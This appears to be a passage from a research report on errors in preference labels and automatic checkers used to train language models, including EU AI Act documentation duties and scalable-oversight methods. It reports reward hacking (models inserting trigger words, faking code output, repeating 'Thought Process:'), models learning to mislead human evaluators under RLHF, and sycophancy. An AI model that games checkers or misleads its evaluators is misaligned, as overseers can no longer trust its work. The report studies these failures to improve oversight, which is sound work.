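Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping some in Anthropic's data. With 10% flipped, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 points of accuracy, too little for most developers to notice. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers had halved by the time 16% were flipped. For the larger model, that took 33%. Flips on close pairs did far more damage than the same number on clear ones. This matters because people are least consistent about close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their strong preferences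 and 59% of their slight ones.

Wu then let each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels flipped picked no better than chance. But the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

### Losses that correct for flips

Developers can adapt the correction for known flip rates to preferences. Most of this work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself to favour the chosen answers. Let *L* be the DPO penalty for the recorded choice and *L*′ the penalty if the choice were reversed. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces *L* with

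[(1 − ε)*L* − ε*L*′] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the corrected loss described earlier, with both flip rates equal, so the effects of the wrong labels again cancel out on average. At ε = 25%, it becomes 1.5*L* − 0.5*L*′. An older variant, conservative DPO, uses (1 − ε)*L* + ε*L*′. It makes the model less confident but does not remove the bias, as *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) explains.

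*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares these methods when 10% to 30% of the labels are flipped. The figures show how often a judge preferred each resulting model to one trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels.

| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 40.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 36.8% |
| Robust DPO | 45.3% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | about 54% |

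Robust DPO recovered roughly half of the loss, although it was given the true flip rate. The last method, the paper's own, weights each pair by how reliable its label seems. It beat training on the unflipped labels, so some of its advantage must come from something other than undoing the artificial flips. The unflipped labels may have contained errors too.

In practice, developers don't know the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests a range of 5% to 20% for most real data, but Anthropic's 63% agreement would be consistent with a rate of 25% or more. The rate also varies between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that estimates a separate rate for each pair, but the developer must then rely on a model to guess which labels are wrong.

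### Errors that favour one kind of answer

None of these corrections helps if annotators consistently prefer the wrong thing. Length is the most familiar example. Zhang and colleagues note that preference data lean towards longer answers overall, even though individuals differ. Reward models also rely on length when the labels give them little else to learn. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs expressing opposite preferences learned to score text formatting.

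A confident tone misleads annotators too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) varied the assertiveness of generated answers and found that this changed how many factual errors people thought they saw. They also report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

Anthropic's reward models had the same fault. In one test about American presidential elections, they scored a fluent answer much higher than an honest "I don't know". The fluent answer said there were 270 electors, but there are 538, and 270 is the number a candidate needs to win. Anthropic had told its crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often chose answers with links that did not work.

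The third bias is agreement with the user, or sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues described the answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as how truthful or well written they were, and calculated how each affected the annotators' choices. Other things being equal, annotators favoured answers that matched the user's stated beliefs.

Newer studies suggest that preference data favour sycophancy less, and less uniformly, than many had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred answers in Anthropic's data and two other collections were somewhat more validating on average, but often there was no difference, and the largest differences tended to occur where the user was right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy inside the models and finds that preference data are not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers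 used in the first training step. Sycophancy therefore probably has several sources, but even a slight bias in the labels can have a large effect on the finished model.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Suppose that, when two answers are otherwise equal, annotators choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing is then worth 0.2 points. If reinforcement learning ran to its optimum, each answer's probability would be proportional to

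π₀ × e^(*r*/β)

With β at 0.1, the 0.2-point lead multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e², or about 7.4. A model that used to agree with mistaken users 30% of the time would now agree 76% of the time, or 96% with β at 0.05. Random flips don't have this effect because they don't give either kind of answer a lead.

Collecting more labels does not remove this bias. With 1,000 such pairs, the developer can estimate the 55% figure to within about three percentage points, and with 100,000, to within about 0.3. The reward model learns the bias more precisely, and the developer cannot tell from the data that the right figure was 50% or less.

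*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that training on human preferences gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that testing a model with the same annotators who trained it would not reveal the problem. Anthropic later split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train a chatbot. Both reward models scored the chatbot's answers alike at first, but the one used in training later gave increasingly higher scores than the other, so the chatbot was exploiting faults peculiar to that reward model. This test cannot detect biases common to all the annotators, because they would be in both halves.

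*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested such training on questions and programming tasks with known answers. Ordinary training, which trained the models to raise human approval, made them better at convincing human evaluators but not more often correct. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the models had learned to give the right answer without a persuasive explanation, so evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Approval was therefore a poor measure of correctness in both experiments.

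### Automatic checkers and AI judges

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer against a key or runs tests on the code. Where no such program exists, they often use a language model as the judge. Both methods make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on competition mathematics. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

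Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker's quality as

*J* = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The rule-based checker has a *J* of about 0.90 and the language model 0.50. If the errors are random, the theory predicts that the model being trained improves whenever *J* is above zero, though more slowly when *J* is small, and gets worse when *J* is below zero. Experiments with programming tasks showed the same threshold at zero.

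Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree about how much error is tolerable. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on programming tasks and found average losses of less than one percentage point with up to 20% of the verdicts flipped, and about two points with 30% flipped. Because they did few runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found losses in mathematics of 8 to 10 points when every answer in the key was wrong, and 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

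The two studies used different kinds of error. The training method samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the verdicts in a group together, and drew a new set of groups each time the model returned to the problems. With a flip rate of 20%, the training signal is correct in 80% of groups and reversed in 20%, so 60% of it remains on average. When they instead flipped single answers or single tests at a rate of only 10%, the best score fell by about four points.

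In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong answers in the key came from the model's own mistakes and stayed the same throughout training, so training kept rewarding errors that the model already tended to make. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, which casts doubt on an earlier study that used these keys and concluded that even entirely wrong labels did little harm. They also corrected 600 real database questions, 62% of which had errors, and training on the corrected versions raised accuracy by 5 to 12%.

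The worst outcomes come from mistakes that a model can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound calculations and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like program code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Few answers contained the trigger word when training began, so the checker's initial error rate did not reveal the problem.

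Real checkers have similar gaps. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a checker that tolerates a small relative error, so it accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Gupta and Joshi report a language-model judge that approved answers because they opened like a piece of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

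Some gaps in tests do little harm because the model never learns to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete tests accepted some faulty programs. The survey reports that this raised the training score by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on new tasks.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, which resolves most of the apparent contradictions. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. In one of these studies, random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21 points, nearly as much as correct rewards did, perhaps because the test questions were already in its training data. Other models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

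A checker's error rate can also change as the model it trains improves. In one study that the survey cites, the share of wrong answers a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as stronger models wrote the answers. A provider that tests its checker only on an early model's answers may therefore greatly underestimate how many wrong answers the checker will reward later.

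## What should a specification of oversight data say?

Oversight data are the human or AI judgements that developers use to score or correct a model during training, such as preference labels and the verdicts of automatic checkers. Nobody can check these judgements without a written specification of what they should record. EU law may require such a specification, depending on whether Article 10 covers these judgements.

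### Are preference labels training data?

The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". Preference labels clearly meet this definition in direct preference optimisation. If there is a separate reward model, a provider could object that the labels are used to fit only that model's parameters, and that the reward model is not part of the product.

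That objection is weak. If it held, the provider of the pneumonia software could train a second model on its faulty labels, train the product on that model's answers, and claim that Article 10 no longer covered the labels. The Commission's guidance for makers of large models also treats these labels as part of training. Its sample description of a training process includes a stage of further training on "a dataset of human preferences".

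Developers use the same kind of judgement for other purposes. Votes that help them choose which version of a model to keep are validation data, and votes on the finished system before its launch are testing data. The verdicts of an AI judge during reinforcement learning are harder to classify, because they help fit the model's parameters but developers may not store them as a data set that an inspector could examine. The provider can at least document how it tested the judge.

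### When another company trained the model

Many companies build their products on a general-purpose model, which another company has trained and which can perform a wide range of tasks. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that builds a recruiting tool this way. The tool sends a job description, a batch of CVs and a fixed prompt to a licensed chatbot system, which returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose to hiring, even if it never alters the model.

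The model's maker has probably influenced those rankings through its preference labels. But Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems, so the maker would have to comply only if it sold one itself, such as a hiring tool.

It is unclear whether the recruiting company is responsible for the maker's labels. Under Article 10(6), only the test data must meet the criteria if a system's development does not use "techniques involving the training of AI models". The company could argue that this applies because it trained nothing, and a regulator could reply that the tool depends entirely on a trained model. The company's reading would mean that nobody has to meet Article 10 for the training data, while the regulator's would make a small company responsible for millions of labels it has never seen. The company must have sound test data under either reading, so it should start with that.

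If the company trains the model further on its own recruiters' preferences, Article 10 clearly covers those labels. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the company also becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if this training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Article 25 gives the company two ways to get information. First, the provider of the original chatbot system must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, such as a tendency to agree with users, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. Second, anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information needed for compliance. This applies to makers of general-purpose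 models even if they release them under an open-source licence.

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) suggests what suppliers could disclose for Article 10, including their quality checks, any available quality metrics and bias assessment results. Schnurr would limit the second duty to suppliers that contract directly with the provider for the high-risk system. The think tank that published the paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and a supplier of AI models would benefit from a narrow duty. Schnurr also proposes having a trusted third party verify sensitive information. For preference labels, an outside auditor could relabel a sample and report the error rate without revealing the data.

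### What makers of general-purpose models must document

Makers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025. Teichmann (2026) writes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that these include "appropriate data governance measures". But the annexes Teichmann cites only list information that makers must document.

*Annex XI* requires a model's maker to describe the training process, the main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". The maker must also describe where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. For models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, the maker must describe "alignment and fine-tuning" where applicable. Companies that build on a model receive less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles them to know the type and origin of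 the data and the curation methods.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) turns these lists into a form that makers can choose to use. Authorities see the answers only on request.

| Information in the form | Suggested length | Authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of training, such as training on human preferences | 400 words | Yes | No |
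| How the maker obtained, selected and annotated the data | 300 words | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and other curation | 300 words | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against identifiable biases | 200 words | Yes | No |

The recruiting company therefore does not automatically learn who labelled the preference data. It can request any further information it needs to comply with the Act, and a maker that has signed the code should normally answer within 14 days, subject to trade secrets. But no entry covers the error rate or how often annotators agreed, so the maker may have no figure to give. The European Parliament notes that following the code does not create a presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models.

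### Three ways a preference label can be wrong

Suppose a patient with a cold tells a chatbot that they need antibiotics. An annotator compares two answers and chooses the one that warmly agrees and suggests how to ask for a prescription. The other answer explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do not work against viruses.

That vote is factually wrong if the annotator was asked which answer is more accurate. It also breaks any guideline that tells annotators to mark down flattery. And it may differ from the annotator's own considered view, if they were in a hurry, liked the friendly tone and would choose the second answer after reading more carefully.

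In other cases, only one of these standards gives an answer. Two replies may both be accurate, but one names the likely illness while the other mainly urges the patient to see a doctor. A guideline can show which is better, though the facts alone cannot. If two replies differ only in style and the guideline does not cover style, the vote can be checked only against the annotator's considered view.

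Some developers publish guidelines for their models' behaviour. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended the document to guide the people who label its data. Under the February 2025 version, models should not be sycophantic, and should provide relevant medical information without giving regulated advice. That version also contains sample answers marked as better or worse, which an auditor can compare with a vote. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution explains the company's reasons at length and relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules. This may suit a model that meets unforeseen situations, but it leaves more votes on which two careful readers could disagree.

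Even a detailed guideline leaves room for dispute. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues asked several strong models whether answers complied with OpenAI's model spec, and the models agreed only moderately with one another. A guideline can also be wrong. If it told annotators always to prefer the more reassuring medical answer, labels that followed it perfectly would endanger patients. A specification should therefore rank factual accuracy above the guideline, and the guideline above the annotator's taste.

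### What to write down, and why

The specification should begin with the exact question that annotators answered. If the question was "Which answer is better?", one annotator may have judged accuracy and another tone, and nobody can later tell which property a vote reflects. A question about a single property is easier to check. The specification should also list the permitted responses, including whether annotators could reject both answers.

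The specification should also give the labeling guideline and its version number. If version 4 calls for shorter answers than version 3 did, an auditor without the version numbers will mistake the change of policy for carelessness. The provider also needs the version numbers to find labels that a new rule has made obsolete.

Annotators must be competent to answer the question. A qualification such as a medical degree is useful evidence of competence, but a test on comparisons with known answers is more direct, and the specification should give its pass mark. A second person should then relabel a random sample without seeing the first label, and both labels should stay in the file. Otherwise the provider can discard the cases where the two disagree and report high agreement among the rest.

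A specification should state error rates by topic and by difficulty, not just overall, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest. If the labels on one topic favour dangerous answers, the model will learn to give dangerous answers on that topic, however good the other labels are.

Relabelling does not reveal a bias that all annotators share, such as a preference for long, confident or agreeable answers. To find such a bias, the provider can ask annotators to compare answers that differ only in the suspect feature. The provider also needs a test set whose answers are based on something other than the annotators' votes, such as official drug information, and are checked by people who did not label the training data.

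Finally, the specification needs a rule for comparisons that nobody can judge. Annotators who are forced to choose will guess, and the guess will look like any other label. If they are allowed to answer "cannot judge", some will do so to avoid hard work, so the provider should mix in difficult comparisons with known answers and track how often each annotator declines them.

### An example: judging medical answers

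Suppose a company builds software that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines, and trains its reward model on 40,000 comparisons. All the details below are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "Which answer is less likely to harm this patient if they follow it?" Options: first, second, no difference, cannot judge |
| Guideline | Version 2.1, attached; facts take priority over style |
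| Annotators | Doctors, and pharmacists for questions about doses; all got at least 45 of 50 test comparisons right |
| Second votes | 4,000 random comparisons; the two annotators disagreed on 620; file B contains every vote |
| Test for agreement bias | 400 comparisons, each shown with and without a mistaken belief stated by the patient |
| Verified test set | 600 comparisons; in each, two outside pharmacists confirmed one answer's error in official drug information |
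| Nobody can judge | 1,800 further comparisons, 1,300 of them about rare diseases; excluded from reward-model training |

The entry test separates good annotators from mediocre ones fairly well. Someone who judges 95% of such comparisons correctly passes 96% of the time, and someone who judges 80% correctly passes 5% of the time.

Three specialists with access to reference works then checked 400 random labels on each topic.

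| Topic | Labels | Wrong in the sample | Error rate | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common complaints | 24,000 | 8 | 2% | 480 |
| Doses and interactions | 10,000 | 24 | 6% | 600 |
| Rare diseases | 6,000 | 60 | 15% | 900 |

The overall error rate is 1,980 in 40,000, or about 5%. Rare diseases make up 15% of the labels but account for 45% of the errors. Within rare diseases, the error rate was higher for difficult comparisons, at 24% for those annotators had marked as close (48 of 200) and 6% for the rest (12 of 200).

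The company had set a limit of 3% for doses because a wrong vote there could teach the software to recommend an overdose. The labels do not meet this limit, so pharmacists have to redo all 10,000, which takes about 670 hours at four minutes each. The specialists' check took 600 hours, at ten minutes per label for each of the three, while the original labelling took about 2,700. This is a substantial amount of time, but a company that paid for the labelling could hardly call the check impossible.

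In the test for agreement bias, annotators chose the correct answer 94% of the time when the patient stated no belief and 88% when the patient stated a mistaken one. The six-point difference has a margin of error of about four points, so the bias is probably real. The company should change the guideline or the annotators' training and repeat the test, because reinforcement learning can magnify even a small bias.

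The error rates also help the company interpret the reward model's results, because agreement with the labels doesn't show how many of the annotators' mistakes the model repeats. Suppose the model agrees with 93% of held-out labels on rare diseases, where 15% of the labels are wrong. Even if the 7% it disagrees with were all wrong, it would still agree with the remaining 8% that are wrong, repeating more than half of the annotators' mistakes.

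Even if the company excludes the 1,800 comparisons that nobody could judge, the reward model will still score answers about rare diseases during reinforcement learning, by extrapolating from cases that people could judge. The company should therefore also leave questions about rare diseases out of that stage, or train the software to refer them to a doctor.

### When evaluators cannot tell right from wrong

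A more serious problem is that evaluators may all feel able to judge a comparison and all be wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A panel of specialists in 1980 would have unanimously rejected an answer that recommended antibiotics, although a bacterium causes most ulcers. None of them would have chosen "cannot judge", and a test set verified against the textbooks of the day would have confirmed their wrong labels.

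Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. Everyone who labels the video will agree that the diamond is safe, and every label will be wrong. The AI may have internal information that the diamond is gone, so the developers train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about what happened.

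Training could produce a reporter that translates the system's internal information into honest answers, or a very different one that predicts what a human who saw the video would conclude. Both give the same answers wherever people label correctly, so the developer cannot use those labels to determine which one training has produced. If the training data include videos that fooled the annotators, the second reporter fits the labels better, so training favours it, and collecting more labels of the same kind makes this worse.

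The argument is theoretical and covers the worst case, so it does not show how often training produces the second kind of reporter. But it shows that no specification based on human judgement can guarantee correct labels beyond what the evaluators can find out. An error nobody could have discovered would probably not count against the provider, because Article 10(3) requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The patient with an ulcer would still get the wrong treatment. If the model had learned about the bacterium from raw data, training it with a reward model based on the panel's votes would even teach it not to mention the bacterium.

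Patients' later outcomes can sometimes expose such errors, subject to the difficulties with outcomes described earlier.

### Critiques and debates

Another approach is to have AI models point out flaws in answers that evaluators might miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models, called critics, to find mistakes in computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the critics' reviews to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated as flawless, which makes them useful for auditing labels. They sometimes invented bugs, but people working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

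In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides. The hope is that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

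Those judges lacked information that the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Evaluators of a medical answer may have all the information and still not understand it. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges and found that debate helped when the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

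The gap in ability between overseer and model also matters. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured it in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%. When the overseer was 400 points weaker than the model, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the task was to find a deliberately hidden flaw in code.

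The researchers in all these experiments could measure success because they knew the right answers. The company with the medical software can likewise test an AI critic on its 600 verified comparisons, by giving the critic to half of its annotators and comparing the two halves' error rates. The company's specification should then name the critic and its version and mark which votes annotators cast with its help. The critic should preferably come from a different underlying model than the software, since related models often share mistakes.
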